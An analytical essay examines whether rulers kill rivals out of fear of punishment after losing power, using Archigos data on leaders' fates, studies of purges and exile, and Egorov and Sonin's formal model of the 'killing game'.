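# Leaders' fate after losing power and the preventive killing of rivals

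## The claim that rulers kill rivals because losing power is dangerous

Some rulers retire after losing power, while others flee abroad, go to prison or die at the hands of their successors. This post-tenure fate depends heavily on how a leader leaves office. *Which Way Out?* (Goemans 2008) found that about 8% of leaders who left office under their country's rules suffered exile, jail or death within a year, compared with 80% of those who lost office in breach of the rules.

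Rulers also remove, and sometimes kill, their ministers and generals, including some who have made no move against the ruler. One explanation is that rulers who expect prison or death after losing power have a reason to kill anyone who might remove them from it. This is plausible, but it depends on four separate claims.

1. Losing power is dangerous, in that fallen rulers suffer something worse than the loss of office.
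2. Rulers expect that danger while they are still in power.
3. Removing a rival makes a fall less likely.
4. The danger leads rulers to kill where they otherwise would not.

The last link, that rulers kill rivals because they fear for their safety after losing power, does not follow from the others. A ruler may be in danger after losing power, know it, and become safer by killing a rival, yet still kill mainly to keep the palace, the treasury and the army.

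### Losing office and removing rivals

Goemans calls an exit regular when a leader leaves office according to the country's explicit rules or established conventions, as after an electoral defeat, at the end of a fixed term or on voluntary retirement. An exit is irregular when it breaks those rules, nearly always through force or the threat of it, as in a revolt, an assassination, defeat in a civil war or a coup. A coup is an attempt by people inside the regime, usually including officers, to remove the ruler unlawfully. The elite are the officials and officers whose positions would let them help in such an attempt. A ruler also governs through the elite, and so cannot simply get rid of them all.

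A purge is a ruler's forced removal of a member of the elite, though not necessarily by killing. Matthews, in *Political purges and their importance for dictators*, notes that some scholars reserve the word for removals that end in jail or death, while others include dismissals and demotions. Matthews proposes to treat a purge as two decisions. The ruler first decides whether to demote the person to a lesser post or expel them from every post. If the ruler expels them, the second decision is whether to also exile, imprison or execute them, or do nothing more.

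Goldring and Matthews give recent examples in *The Logic of Autocratic Purges*. Kim Jong Un executed his uncle Jang Song Thaek in 2013. In the same year, Xi Jinping imprisoned Bo Xilai, the former party secretary of Chongqing. A mild purge can later become harsher. King Salman of Saudi Arabia dismissed his crown prince, Muhammad bin Nayef, in 2017, and the authorities arrested bin Nayef in 2020 and charged him with treason.

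Purges do not usually end in execution. *To Purge or Not to Purge?* (Goldring and Matthews 2021) follows 572 members of sixteen ruling bodies, among them the Soviet Politburo and the Chilean junta, and counts 91 purges. Of the people removed, 28 suffered no further punishment, 10 went into exile, 31 went to prison and 22 were executed. The sixteen bodies are not a random sample of dictatorships, so the proportions are rough. Even so, about three in four of these victims escaped execution, so explaining why rulers purge rivals does not by itself explain why they kill them.

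The counts also depend on definitions. Sudduth (2016), in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships*, includes demotions and replacements under "elite elimination", whereas Goldring and Matthews count only people who lost every leading post. A general moved to a lesser command would therefore appear in Sudduth's figures but not in theirs. Baturo and Olar warn that researchers may lump together distinct actions such as purges and reshuffles. Sudduth (2026), in *Double-Edged Swords*, still uses the broad sense, discussing leaders who fire their top generals under the heading of military purges.

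The killings that matter most for the explanation are preventive, meaning that the ruler kills a person for what that person might do later. Goldring and Matthews describe a case from Angola in the 1970s in which the killing instead punished an attack already attempted. President Agostinho Neto had his interior minister, Nito Alves, expelled from the ruling party's Politburo for factionalism, then let him go free while an investigation continued. Alves used the time to organise a coup. It failed, but his followers killed seven hostages from the elite, and Neto then had Alves executed. If Neto had killed Alves when he was expelled, the killing would have been preventive.

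In practice, it is hard to tell whether a ruler killed a rival to stop a plot or to prevent a future one, because a ruler who wants a rival dead can always allege a plot. By Sudduth's account, Saddam Hussein typically announced the names of officers he suspected of disloyalty and meant to execute. A ruler may suspect an officer of disloyalty because the officer is plotting, or only because he would be good at it.

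### When a killing pays

Algebra makes the fourth link precise. Let B be the value of power, meaning everything a ruler gains by staying in power, apart from avoiding punishment. Let F be the punishment the ruler expects after losing power, not counting the loss of B. F is an expected value, so it is half as large for a ruler who sees an even chance of execution as for one who is certain of it.

If the chance of a fall is p, the ruler can expect (1 − p)B − pF, which equals B − p(B + F). A fall therefore costs the whole sum B + F, since the ruler loses the prize and suffers the punishment too. Now suppose that killing a rival cuts the chance of a fall by d and costs k, where k might cover the loss of an able general or the money needed to quiet the general's friends. The killing pays when

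d(B + F) > k.

Suppose d = 0.05, B = 10 and k = 1, in arbitrary units. A ruler with F = 0, who can expect a safe retirement, gains 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 from killing the rival. That is less than the cost, so the ruler spares the rival. A ruler with F = 20 gains 0.05 × 30 = 1.5, which is more than the cost, and kills the rival. The two rulers differ only in what awaits them after losing power, so here fear of punishment does explain the killing.

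A third ruler, with B = 30 and F = 0, also gains 1.5 by killing and does so, with no fear of prison or execution. An observer who sees the second and third rulers kill learns only that B + F exceeds k/d, which is 20 in this example, not how much of the sum is F. A purge on its own is therefore not evidence that a ruler feared for his life. F changes the decision from sparing the rival to killing him only when B alone falls short of k/d and B + F exceeds it.

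The chance of falling, p, no longer appears in the rule. A ruler who is likely to fall has no more reason to kill a particular general than a secure ruler has, unless the general's death would change that chance by more. If the death would not change it at all, d is zero and the killing is not worthwhile, however much the ruler fears losing power.

Killing rivals can also make a ruler more likely to lose power. By one estimate that Goldring and Matthews cite, Francisco Macías Nguema of Equatorial Guinea had ten of the twelve ministers in his first cabinet murdered. His nephew Teodoro Obiang, the deputy defence minister, feared that he would be next, seized power in 1979 and had Macías shot. Milder purges can backfire too. Sudduth lists President Obote of Uganda, who tried to undermine his army commander Idi Amin and lost power to him in 1971, and Nawaz Sharif of Pakistan, who dismissed General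 Pervez Musharraf in 1999 and was under arrest within 17 hours. Sudduth points out that a dismissed officer keeps influence over supporters for some time, and the ruler is vulnerable until loyal replacements are established. Killing many of the elite at once could prevent this period of vulnerability, but such massacres are rare, and a ruler who can carry one out must already control the secret police.

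The rule also has to allow for alternatives to killing. Suppose that prison would cut the chance of a fall by 0.04, nearly as much as death would, and that the ruler would lose only 0.4 by using it. The ruler with B = 10 and F = 20 then chooses jail, because he nets 0.8 from jailing the rival and 0.5 from killing him. Killing cuts the chance of a fall by a further 0.01, but the ruler loses a further 0.6, so he prefers it only if B + F exceeds 60, or F exceeds 50. A ruler therefore has reason to purge a rival at a much lower fear of punishment than he has reason to kill one, and the gap depends on how safely he can hold a living rival.

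### From Xenophon to the study of leaders' incentives

Most of these quantities have a counterpart in Xenophon's *Hiero*, an imagined conversation between the poet Simonides and Hiero, the tyrant of Syracuse. Xenophon wrote it in the fourth century BC and set it in the fifth (Gray 1989, *Xenophon's Hiero and the Meaning of the Wise Man and Tyrant*). It is literature, not evidence of what the real Hiero thought. Simonides supposes that men rush into tyranny for honour, which is a view about B. Hiero answers that bows from frightened people are not honours, and that the tyrant lives "like one condemned by the judgment of all men to die".

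Simonides then asks why no tyrant ever gives up power if tyranny is so wretched. Hiero replies that tyranny "cannot even be got rid of", because no tyrant could repay everyone he has robbed, serve all the prison terms he has inflicted, or give up a life for each person he has put to death. In modern terms, F is large because of what the tyrant has already done.

Xenophon's dialogue also describes preventive killing. Hiero says that tyrants fear the brave because they might strike for freedom, the wise because they might plot, and the upright because the people might want them as leaders. None of these people need have done anything yet. When tyrants get rid of them "through fear", they have only the unjust, the vicious and the servile left to employ. But Xenophon keeps this complaint separate from the one about the danger of losing power. Hiero does not say that he removes brave men because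 of what would happen to him out of office, and the modern explanation needs that connection.

The idea that power is hard to leave also appears elsewhere in Greek writing. In Plutarch's *Life of Solon*, friends urge Solon, the Athenian lawgiver, to become tyrant, and he answers that tyranny is "a lovely place, but there was no way down from it". Machiavelli, in *Discourses on the first Ten (Books) of Titus Livius*, argued from the successor's side that a prince is not secure while those he has stripped of power are alive, and that favours will not reliably win them over. His examples come from the early kings of Rome. The sons of Ancus had Tarquinius Priscus killed, and Tarquinius Superbus brought about the death of Servius Tullius.

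Goemans gives much the same account of why irregular exits end so badly. Successful plotters want to make it hard or impossible for the deposed leader to gather support and return. The deposed leader might promise to stay out of politics, but the promise is hard to believe, which political scientists call a commitment problem. F therefore comes largely from preventive killing by others, who now see the fallen ruler as a dangerous rival.

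For decades after Anthony Downs's *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957), political scientists commonly made the simplifying assumption that leaders choose policies to stay in office as long as they can. Goemans argued that leaders have reason to care about how they lose power as well as whether they lose it, because the way they lose it largely determines what happens to them afterwards. An earlier study by Goemans applied this idea to German and Russian leaders who kept fighting in the First World War after they knew they were losing.

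*Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* (Egorov and Sonin, 2023) turns Hiero's complaint into a formal model. In the model, a ruler who represses the opposition is less likely to face a challenge in the next period. But if the ruler later falls, the new leader is more likely to repress them, because someone with a record of repression might return to power and repress again.

That complicates the simple rule, which treats F as fixed. If killing a rival also adds an amount G to the punishment for a later fall, the gain becomes d(B + F) − (p − d)G. For the ruler with B = 10 and F = 20, if the initial chance of a fall, p, is 0.3 and G = 4, the gain drops from 1.5 to 0.5. This is below the cost of 1, so the ruler now spares the rival. With G included, a higher chance of falling makes killing less worthwhile. But a ruler who has already killed enough to expect execution has little more to fear from another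 killing, so G is close to zero while F is high. On this reasoning, fear explains later killings more easily than early ones.

### What evidence each link would need

To show that losing power is dangerous, researchers need records of what happened to all leaders, including forgotten ones who retired quietly, grouped by how they left power. Goemans's 80% figure combines exile and death, but the records need to separate them because a ruler deciding whether to kill would probably weigh them very differently.

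A ruler acts on what he thinks will happen to him, which records of leaders' fates don't show. He may believe himself invulnerable, or expect to be murdered in a country where fallen leaders usually retire comfortably. Evidence of what he expected has to come from his private papers, minutes of meetings, remarks to confidants, or steps that make sense only if he was preparing for a bad end.

Comparing rulers who purged rivals with rulers who did not could give a misleading picture of whether removing a rival makes a fall less likely. Sudduth's main argument is that dictators purge when the elite's ability to mount a coup is temporarily low, because only then can they do so without provoking one. If she is right, rulers who purge would tend to survive the following months anyway, and a researcher making the simple comparison would mistake that existing safety for an effect of the purge. A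 fair test has to compare rulers who faced similar threats at the time.

The claim that danger makes rulers kill when they otherwise would not needs the most evidence. The ideal evidence would be a comparison of two sets of rulers with equally valuable offices and equally threatening rivals, where one set faced death after losing power and the other could retire on a pension. More killing in the first set would support the explanation. If the first set purged more rivals by every method but killed no greater share of them, that would support only a weaker version. Finding that rulers who have killed rivals have the most to fear would settle little, since the killings may have caused the danger. It therefore matters whether the danger came before the killings. The reasons rulers gave at the time also matter, though a ruler who has just killed a colleague has a strong incentive to call it self-defence.

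## Records of what happened to leaders after they lost power

Goemans's figure of 80% includes both rulers who fled abroad with a fortune and rulers who faced a firing squad. Separating these outcomes requires looking at each leader's case.

The best records of leaders' fates after losing power come from the Archigos dataset. *Introducing Archigos* (2009), by Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza, describes a version that covers 188 countries from 1875 to 2004. It has 3,025 entries, one for each period a leader spent in office. It includes obscure presidents who went home after leaving office as well as Mussolini and Ceaușescu.

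### How Archigos records a fall

Goemans and colleagues first had to identify the effective leader, the person who exercised power in practice. In parliamentary systems this is the prime minister, in presidential systems the president, and in communist states usually the chairman of the party. For Finland, France and Portugal, which mix the parliamentary and presidential systems, they choose the president, who typically controls foreign policy. Rafael Trujillo kept running the Dominican Republic between 1938 and 1942 even though he did not hold the presidency, so a record based on titles would wrongly show him retiring in 1938.

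The dataset also records how each leader entered and left office. A leader can enter regularly, irregularly (by a coup, for example) or by being installed by another state. Exits are classified the same way, with additional categories for natural death and retirement because of illness. If officers depose a president and the vice-president takes over as the constitution provides, the president's exit is irregular but the vice-president's entry is regular. An exit counts as removal by a foreign state only if that state intervened directly, such as by invading. The coups against Mossadeq in Iran and Allende in Chile count as irregular exits because domestic forces carried them out, regardless of any foreign role in arranging them.

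Goemans and colleagues classify each leader's fate in the year after losing power as no punishment, exile, imprisonment or death. House arrest counts as imprisonment. Refuge in an embassy counts as exile, since the law treats embassy ground as foreign. If a leader suffers more than one punishment, they record only the most severe. They stop at one year because punishment soon after a leader's fall is probably for what he did in office, while later punishment may be for something he did afterwards.

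### How often fallen leaders die

The table gives the number of leaders from 1875 to 2004 with each fate, and their share of the row.

| How the leader left | No punishment | Exile | Prison | Death | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular exit | 1,762 (93%) | 93 (5%) | 35 (2%) | 3 (0.2%) | 1,893 |
| Ill health | 37 (90%) | 3 (7%) | 1 (2%) | 0 | 41 |
| Irregular exit, domestic forces | 110 (19%) | 241 (43%) | 102 (18%) | 114 (20%) | 567 |
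| Removal by a foreign state | 16 (22%) | 39 (54%) | 16 (22%) | 1 (1%) | 72 |
| All | 1,925 (75%) | 376 (15%) | 154 (6%) | 118 (5%) | 2,573 |

Of 2,573 exits from power, 118 (4.6%) were followed by the leader's death. All but four of these deaths followed irregular removal by domestic forces, after which the risk of death was one in five. The risk after a regular exit was about one in 630, less than a hundredth as high. That comparison rests on only three deaths after regular exits, and six deaths would have halved the ratio between the two risks.

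In the rule d(B + F) > k, F is what a ruler expects to suffer if he falls. A general with troops threatens an irregular fall, so the death rate of one in five for such falls is a better guide to F than the overall 4.6%. Still, leaders who fell irregularly were twice as likely to go into exile as to die.

F then depends on how a ruler weighs these outcomes. Suppose he counts death as 100 units of punishment, prison as 50 and exile as 20. The expected punishment is about 38 after an irregular exit and 2 after a regular one. If he doesn't mind exile at all, the expected punishment after an irregular exit drops to 29, and if he considers exile as bad as prison, it rises to 50. The risk of death contributes 20 units to each of these totals for an irregular exit, and much of the rest depends on how bad he considers exile.

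Goemans's own table covers a shorter period, 1919 to 2003, and 1,802 exits. After irregular exits, 20% of leaders escaped punishment, 41% went into exile, 22% went to prison and 18% died. After regular exits, one leader in 1,298 died. The death rate after irregular exits is slightly lower than in the Archigos table, seemingly because the definitions differ. Goemans's irregular exits appear to include 43 removals by foreign forces, which have a separate row in the Archigos table, and foreign forces seldom killed the leaders they deposed, at least within a year. Combining the two Archigos rows gives 115 deaths in 639 exits, also 18%.

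Goemans also estimated the chance of an irregular exit within five years, with other characteristics at their averages. It was 21% for an autocrat who had come to power irregularly and 14% for one who had come to power regularly. If 18% of irregular exits end in death in both cases, the five-year chance of such a death is about 4% for the first autocrat and about 2.5% for the second. The same calculation gives about 1% for a prime minister who entered regularly in a parliamentary democracy, but that is probably too high because it assumes that deposed democrats die as often as deposed dictators.

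A ruler could feel fairly secure with a 4% risk over five years. He would still have reason to care about a particular general, because preventing a coup would spare him the far worse outcomes that follow one.

Leaders are mostly removed by people they can purge, such as generals, rather than by crowds, which they cannot. Goemans and colleagues recorded who removed leaders after 1918. Of the 501 leaders who fell irregularly or to a foreign state, 334 lost power to the military or to others inside the government, 54 to rebels and 31 to popular protest. The published tables do not show whether coups ended in death more or less often than revolts did, so the one-in-five risk of death is an average over different kinds of exit.

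### Which dictators fare worst

The Archigos table lists Wim Kok among the leaders who retired safely. Kok, the Dutch prime minister, resigned over his country's part in the Srebrenica massacre and went on to well-paid seats on company boards. A dictator cannot infer from Kok's case, or from other peaceful retirements, that he would be safe if he retired, because the leaders who retire peacefully may be the ones few people wanted to punish.

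Dictators are punished far more often than leaders in general. The political scientist Abel Escribà-Folch found in *Accountable for what?* (2013) that 47% of dictators who lost power between 1946 and 2004 suffered prison, exile or death, compared with 25% of all the leaders in the Archigos table. The kind of dictatorship made a large difference. In personalist regimes, a single ruler and a narrow circle control policy, rather than a ruling party, a royal family or the military as an institution. Escribà-Folch found that personalist rulers were more likely than other autocrats to die or go into exile, and that military and personalist rulers were more likely to go to prison than monarchs or the heads of single-party regimes.

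Matching a classification of autocracies since 1946 to the fates recorded in Archigos shows that 69% of personalist dictators faced exile, prison or death after losing power, compared with 37% of rulers in dominant-party regimes. Monarchs and military rulers fell in between. A personalist ruler's regime usually falls with him, so his enemies decide what happens to him, while a party can stay in power after its leader loses it and leave that decision to his old allies.

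A leader's fate also depends on the kind of regime that comes next. When one dictatorship replaced another, 14% of the outgoing leaders died, 22% went to prison and 38% went into exile. When a democracy replaced a dictatorship, the figures were 6%, 11% and 23%. Rulers of dominant-party regimes gained most from a democratic successor. Of these rulers, 80% were unharmed when a democracy followed, compared with 36% when a new autocracy did. For personalist rulers, the shares were 36% and 16%.

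An earlier study, *El destino de los dictadores tras el poder* (Escribà-Folch, 2008), reports a figure close to the combined 17% who died or went to prison after a transition to democracy. It found that new democracies tried or imprisoned 13.9% of the dictators they replaced between 1946 and 2000, or 18% when assassinations and summary executions are included. But only 29% of the dictators in the study had a democratic successor. Most were replaced by another authoritarian government, which is more dangerous for a former dictator.

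Some rulers arrange their own protection. In *Dealing with Dictators*, Albertus and Menaldo (2014) studied transitions to democracy from 1875 to 2004 and found that outgoing dictators who left their own constitution in force were less likely to suffer severe punishment. For such rulers, F depends partly on what they can negotiate before they go, and a ruler who has secured good terms has less need to kill rivals.

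One criterion for classifying a regime as personalist is whether the dictator has had other officers killed or jailed. A ruler who purges his officers is therefore more likely to be put in that group, and the group's bad fates may partly result from the purges. So the 69% figure for personalist dictators cannot show that the danger came before the killing.

It is unclear whether harsher rulers fare worse after losing power. Xenophon's Hiero assumed that a tyrant's crimes made it unsafe for him to step down, but *Accountable for what?* found that economic crises and defeats made a dictator more likely to go to prison. New governments may be punishing failure as much as cruelty, or failure may leave a ruler too weak to protect himself.

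Kubota, Hidaka and Yukawa (2022), in *The Post-Exile Fate of Leaders*, plotted exiled leaders by their human rights record, using a five-point scale based on US State Department reports. They saw no clear pattern. Both brutal and comparatively mild rulers went into exile, in earlier and later decades. But the plot is weak evidence against Hiero's view because it includes only exiles, and the cruellest rulers may more often have died before they reached the border.

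### Whether exile is a punishment

Exile is the most common fate after an irregular exit, and most research counts it as a punishment alongside prison and death. Kubota and colleagues doubted that it should be counted this way. They followed 91 leaders who went into exile after political upheavals between 1970 and 2014. Their list began with the 85 leaders whom Archigos records as exiled after an irregular exit. They dropped three who had not really been in exile and added nine others, including Viktor Yanukovych of Ukraine.

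Some of these exiles were hardly punished. Archbishop Makarios, whom a coup drove from Cyprus in 1974, addressed the UN Security Council from abroad and returned as president within five months. General Ovando Candía of Bolivia spent only one day in the Argentine embassy. Others died in exile. Pascal Lissouba of the Republic of the Congo wanted to go home for more than 22 years but died in France. Zine El Abidine Ben Ali of Tunisia, who faced a life sentence at home, died in Saudi Arabia, which had banned him from political activity.

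By the time of the study, 53 of the 91 exiles, or 58%, had returned home. They had spent six and a half years away on average, with wide variation, and more than 70% of them returned with their government's permission. Almost half of the exiles had some political influence at home while abroad, and a quarter stayed on as head of their party. About a third faced prosecution at home, and a third moved to another host country, by choice or because they had to. Assassins killed only two of those who died in exile, Juan José Torres of Bolivia and Anastasio Somoza of Nicaragua.

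In *Life after exile*, a later version of this research, Hidaka, Kubota and Yukawa (2025) make a more striking claim: "the majority of exiled leaders eventually return home and resume power". If that were so, exile would often be little more than an interruption in a leader's rule, and F would be far smaller than the Archigos table suggests.

The 2022 counts support the claim that most exiles return home, but not that most resume power, at least if power means the office the leader lost. Of the 53 who returned, 58% (about 31 people) held public office again, and "an additional 19%" (about ten) became head of state again. It is unclear whether those ten are among the 31. If they are not, 41 of the 91 exiles (45%) regained some public office, which is still short of a majority. About one exile in nine became head of state again. Unless the published dataset differs sharply from the 2022 version,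 "resume power" is true of most exiles only if one leaves out those who never came home and counts a cabinet seat as power.

Leaders also often choose exile. Kubota and colleagues quote the political scientist Mitchell Radtke's observation that leaders flee to avoid death or imprisonment. So the 241 exiles in the Archigos table include leaders who escaped those fates. If they had been unable to leave, some of them would have been among the 102 in prison or the 114 dead. The death rate of one in five comes from a group in which many rulers had somewhere to go, so a ruler who can't flee should expect a higher risk.

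Safe exile may have become harder for leaders to find. In OpenGlobalRights' *Leaders, exile, and the dilemmas of international justice*, the political scientist Daniel Krcmaric notes that Ferdinand Marcos retired to Hawaii, Jean-Claude Duvalier to the French Riviera and Idi Amin to a villa in Saudi Arabia. Krcmaric argues that the growing willingness to prosecute atrocities across borders has made exile less dependable, and that rulers such as Muammar Gaddafi held on to power until the end partly for that reason. *I'll Be Back?* (Krcmaric and Escribà-Folch, 2023) presents evidence that exiled rulers can destabilise the countries they left, which gives a new government a motive to stop them leaving.

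For explaining preventive killing, it is safer to measure the danger of losing power by prison and death, without counting exile. Prison and death together befell 38% of leaders after irregular exits by domestic forces. Exile can be a long misery for a leader without money or a friendly host, but for one who has both, it adds little to the loss of office itself, which B already covers.

### Deaths in office and late trials

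The figure of one in five depends on what counts as a death after losing power. Goemans and colleagues say they leave the fate blank for leaders who died in office, but they treat assassination as an irregular exit and do not specify which fate an assassinated leader receives. Their totals suggest that many such leaders count as killed. Archigos has 577 irregular exits by domestic forces and a known fate for 567 of them, so at most ten can be blank. Lone assassins killed 24 leaders after 1918, so at least 14 of these leaders must have a recorded fate, which can hardly be anything but death. Zia ul-Haq of Pakistan, who died in a plane crash in 1988 while still president, also appears in one of their lists with the fate "Death".

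This matters because purging the elite does not stop a lone gunman. If all 24 of these leaders are in the table, removing them leaves 90 deaths in 543 exits and lowers the death rate from 20% to 17%. Leaders killed by plotters during a coup are different because a ruler might hope to escape that fate by killing the plotters first, even though such deaths are not, strictly speaking, punishment after losing power.

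The 184 leaders in Archigos who died naturally in office, including Stalin and Mao, are a more awkward gap, because they never lost power and so have no later fate to record. If some of them kept power by killing everyone who might have removed them, the table leaves out the rulers for whom killing worked and includes those for whom it failed and those who never tried it. Nobody can know what would have happened to Stalin in retirement, so leaving him out could make losing power look either safer or more dangerous than it would have been for rulers like him.

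The one-year limit leaves out some later punishments. In a list of transitions to democracy since 1974, Goemans and colleagues record no punishment for Augusto Pinochet of Chile and exile for Alberto Fujimori of Peru. Escribà-Folch points out that prosecutors pursued both men, and Hissène Habré of Chad, many years after they had left power. A ruler who looks far ahead would add some of this risk to F, but he would probably give it less weight than the risk of imminent execution. The risk of a later trial also gives him little reason to kill a particular general unless that general's coup would make a trial more likely.

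### Newer data and recent falls

*Archigos* has grown since 2009. Version 4.1 runs to the end of 2015, so it includes the Arab uprisings, and the notes explaining individual cases now fill almost 900 pages. Readers who doubt how Archigos treats a particular assassination can check the notes.

The Leader Survival Data go back further, to 1789. In the *Codebook* to these data, Chatterton, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) separate several kinds of irregular exit that are combined in Archigos: loss of power to domestic opponents, assassination or forced suicide, and death in battle in a civil or foreign war. Researchers could use these categories to exclude deaths in office cleanly. The data also give each leader's year of death, so researchers could identify leaders who died soon after losing power. But no variable records what happened to leaders after office, so a death in the year after a coup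 might be an execution or a heart attack. Researchers can therefore use the data to correct parts of the Archigos table, but not to replace it.

Neither dataset's published fates cover the rulers who have fallen since 2024, but the coding rules are easy to apply to them. Bashar al-Assad of Syria fled to Moscow in December 2024 as rebels took Damascus. Good Authority's *Is exile a dead end* (2026) repeats reports that he spends his time on fine dining, luxury shopping and video games. Sheikh Hasina of Bangladesh fled to India in August 2024 after mass protests. Umaro Sissoco Embaló of Guinea-Bissau fled to Senegal when the army ousted him in November 2025, according to the Kenyan newspaper Nation. All three cases would count as irregular exits followed by exile. US forces seized Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela in January 2026 and took him to New York for trial, which would count as a foreign removal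 followed by prison.

None of the four leaders died while losing power, but this does not show that losing power has become safer. If one in five irregular exits ends in death, three in a row will involve no deaths about half the time.

The one-year limit can leave out important events, as it does for Hasina. In November 2025, fifteen months after she fled, a court in Dhaka sentenced her to death in her absence, but Archigos would still record her fate as exile, the same as Assad's. Joseph Kabila, who left office in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2019, would count as unpunished, although by 2025 he was living in self-imposed exile. *The Power Hangover* (Owusu 2025) describes how nervous the Congolese authorities became when he signalled that he meant to return.

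### What a ruler could learn from the record

Researchers use the averages in the Archigos dataset as a stand-in for what rulers expected, though probably few rulers have ever seen those figures. It is easy to make this substitution without noticing. Goemans and colleagues write that autocrats like Saddam Hussein see punishment after office as very likely, but they cite nothing that Saddam said or did as evidence. His fear is plausible, but it is also what one would assume from the averages alone.

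A ruler would more naturally judge his risk by what had happened to his predecessors, and in some countries they had fared far worse than average. In Haiti, 64% of the leaders in Archigos suffered punishment after losing office. Goemans and colleagues describe the eight presidents who fell between December 1908 and July 1915. Four went into exile, one went to prison, one died in an explosion and one was executed. The last, Vilbrun Guillaume Sam, took refuge in the French legation, but a mob dragged him out, impaled him on the fence and tore him apart.

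Sam would have known what had happened to the others when he took office. Goemans and colleagues offer two reasons why someone might still accept the presidency. Whoever holds power may persecute a contender who stays out of it, and a president could amass a great deal of money. In the model, a man who accepts the presidency expecting to fall with probability p must think that (1 − p)B is worth more than pF, or at least that the gamble is better than what he faces outside office. A president who was terrified of losing power and one who thought he would be the exception could both make this choice, so the list of fates can't be used to tell them apart.

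## Models of when a winner kills a defeated rival

Successors usually decided the fate of the rulers they replaced, and had to consider that someone might one day decide theirs. Egorov and Sonin's *The Killing Game* (2005) models both decisions together. The simple rule takes F, the punishment a ruler expects after a fall, as given, whereas in this model F results from the decisions rulers make about one another.

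### The killing game

The game has one ruler, one challenger and an endless supply of replacements. Each period runs as follows.

1. The challenger attacks, and the ruler loses the fight with probability p.
2. The winner rules for that period and gains Y, the value of one period in power.
3. The winner executes the loser or spares him.
4. A spared loser gets nothing that period and attacks again in the next one.
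5. An executed loser suffers D, the cost of dying. A new challenger appears in the next period with probability μ. Otherwise the winner has a quiet period, in which he rules without a fight.

Players discount the future by a factor β, so a gain one period away counts for β times as much as the same gain now. B is the value of power, and Y is one period's worth of it. D is the punishment, and F is D multiplied by the chance of suffering it.

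Executing a defeated rival delays the next challenge to the winner but damages his reputation. Every player in the game knows how many losers each of the others has executed. When a winner decides what to do with a defeated ruler, he uses that ruler's record to predict how the ruler would treat him after a comeback, not to punish him for past executions.

Suppose a ruler has killed so often that any successor is certain to execute him. He executes every rival he defeats, because another execution cannot make losing power any worse for him and may bring a quiet period. If a newcomer defeats this ruler and spares him, the newcomer must fight him again in the next period and will die if he loses. The newcomer therefore executes the old ruler, even if he has never killed anyone and would prefer to keep his record clean.

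This amounts to a talion law, or an eye for an eye. A winner is certain to kill a defeated rival only if whoever defeats him would be certain to kill him in turn, because sparing a ruler who always kills would be too dangerous.

Egorov and Sonin predict from this that executions come in runs, because whoever overthrows a killer has to kill in turn. They list countries where at least two fallen leaders died violently within fifty years, among them Iraq, Bangladesh, Nigeria and Liberia. Afghanistan had three such deaths in under two years: Daoud in 1978, then Taraki and Amin in 1979. These runs are weak evidence for the model, because a country with murderous factions would have them whatever its rulers thought about reputation. In addition, Soviet troops killed Amin, and they had no need to fear his comeback.

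### When sparing can last

An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only his own strategy. In the killing game, everyone executing every loser is always an equilibrium. If a winner expects to be executed after his next defeat whether or not he spares his rival now, sparing the rival only guarantees him a fight in the next period.

Mutual sparing is harder to sustain. A winner who has never killed a rival and spares this one gives up the chance to rule unchallenged, but he survives his own defeats and can return to power. Whether sparing leaves him better off depends on the model's parameter values.

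In this example, Y = 1, β = 0.9 and p = 0.4, so the ruler wins 60% of his fights, and he has no moral aversion to killing. In the 2005 version of the game, a new challenger appears after at most one quiet period. Here, a new challenger appears with probability μ = 0.1 in each period after an execution until one comes, so an average of nine quiet periods pass first.

If everyone spares, the same two players fight for ever and take turns in power. Write M for the value of winning a fight in this world of mutual sparing, and L for the value of losing one:

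M = Y + β[(1 − p)M + pL]

L = β[pM + (1 − p)L]

The winner gains Y now and enters the next fight as ruler, while the loser gains nothing and enters it as challenger. Together they collect Y in every period, so M + L = Y/(1 − β) = 10. Subtracting the second line from the first gives M − L = Y/[1 − β(1 − 2p)] = 1/0.82, or about 1.2. M is therefore about 5.6 and L about 4.4, and neither depends on D because nobody dies.

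Now write A for the value of winning to a ruler who always kills, and whom any successor will kill:

A = Y + β[(1 − μ)A + μ((1 − p)A − pD)]

Solving for A gives (Y − βμpD)/(1 − β + βμp), which is (1 − 0.036D)/0.136 with these numbers. A is about 6.0 if D = 5 and about 4.7 if D = 10. A ruler who has killed his rival has a 4% chance of falling in the next period, compared with 40% for one who has spared his rival, but he can't return to power after he falls.

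A winner with a clean record compares 5.6 with A. He does better by killing when D = 5, so mutual sparing breaks down at the first opportunity, but he does better by sparing when D = 10. Sparing becomes the better choice once D passes about 6.6, meaning that a ruler would give up more than about six and a half periods in power to avoid death.

Past that point, sparing is possible but not guaranteed. With D = 10, each winner gets 5.6 if all winners spare their rivals and 4.7 if all kill them, but a winner who spares his rival while everyone else kills gets about −0.1.

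A ruler with a clean record is tempted to kill only if a long quiet period follows, so the threshold is very sensitive to how long the quiet lasts. If a new challenger appears with probability 0.2 instead of 0.1, sparing becomes possible once D passes about 0.5. If the probability is 0.05, D has to pass about 19. Under the 2005 rule of at most one quiet period, always killing is worth no more than 3.6 even to a ruler who doesn't mind dying, so with these numbers mutual sparing is possible whatever D is.

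Egorov and Sonin use this reasoning to make a prediction about dynasties. Where only a few princes can claim the throne, killing one leaves few others to take his place, so μ is low. In nineteenth-century Latin America, including Venezuela, more people could contend for power, so executing a rival gave the winner less security.

### How a harsher fate can restrain killing

Under the simple rule, killing benefits a ruler when d(B + F) > k, so a ruler with more to fear has more reason to kill. In the example, a higher D led a ruler to stop killing. Comparing the values of each choice shows that the two results apply to rulers in different situations.

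| Winner's situation | Choice | D = 5 | D = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successors kill only those who have killed | Spare | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| | Kill | 6.0 | 4.7 |
| Any successor will kill him | Spare | 2.5 | −0.1 |
| | Kill | 6.0 | 4.7 |

For a ruler whom any successor will kill, doubling the punishment D from 5 to 10 raises the gain from an execution from 3.6 to 4.8. The simple rule, which describes the killing game for a ruler with no reputation left to protect, gives exactly these figures. An execution cuts the ruler's chance of falling in the next period from 40% to 4%, so d is 0.36. The gain comes one period later, so it is discounted by a factor of 0.9. When D is 5, the ruler's value of power, A, is 6.0, and the gain is 0.9 × 0.36 × (6.0 + 5), or 3.6.

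A ruler who has never killed a rival, in a world where others spare theirs, starts with F = 0. Killing a rival raises the punishment for his next fall from nothing to D. This increase is the extra punishment G from the earlier extension of the rule, at its full size. Doubling D turns his gain of 0.4 from killing into a loss of 0.9.

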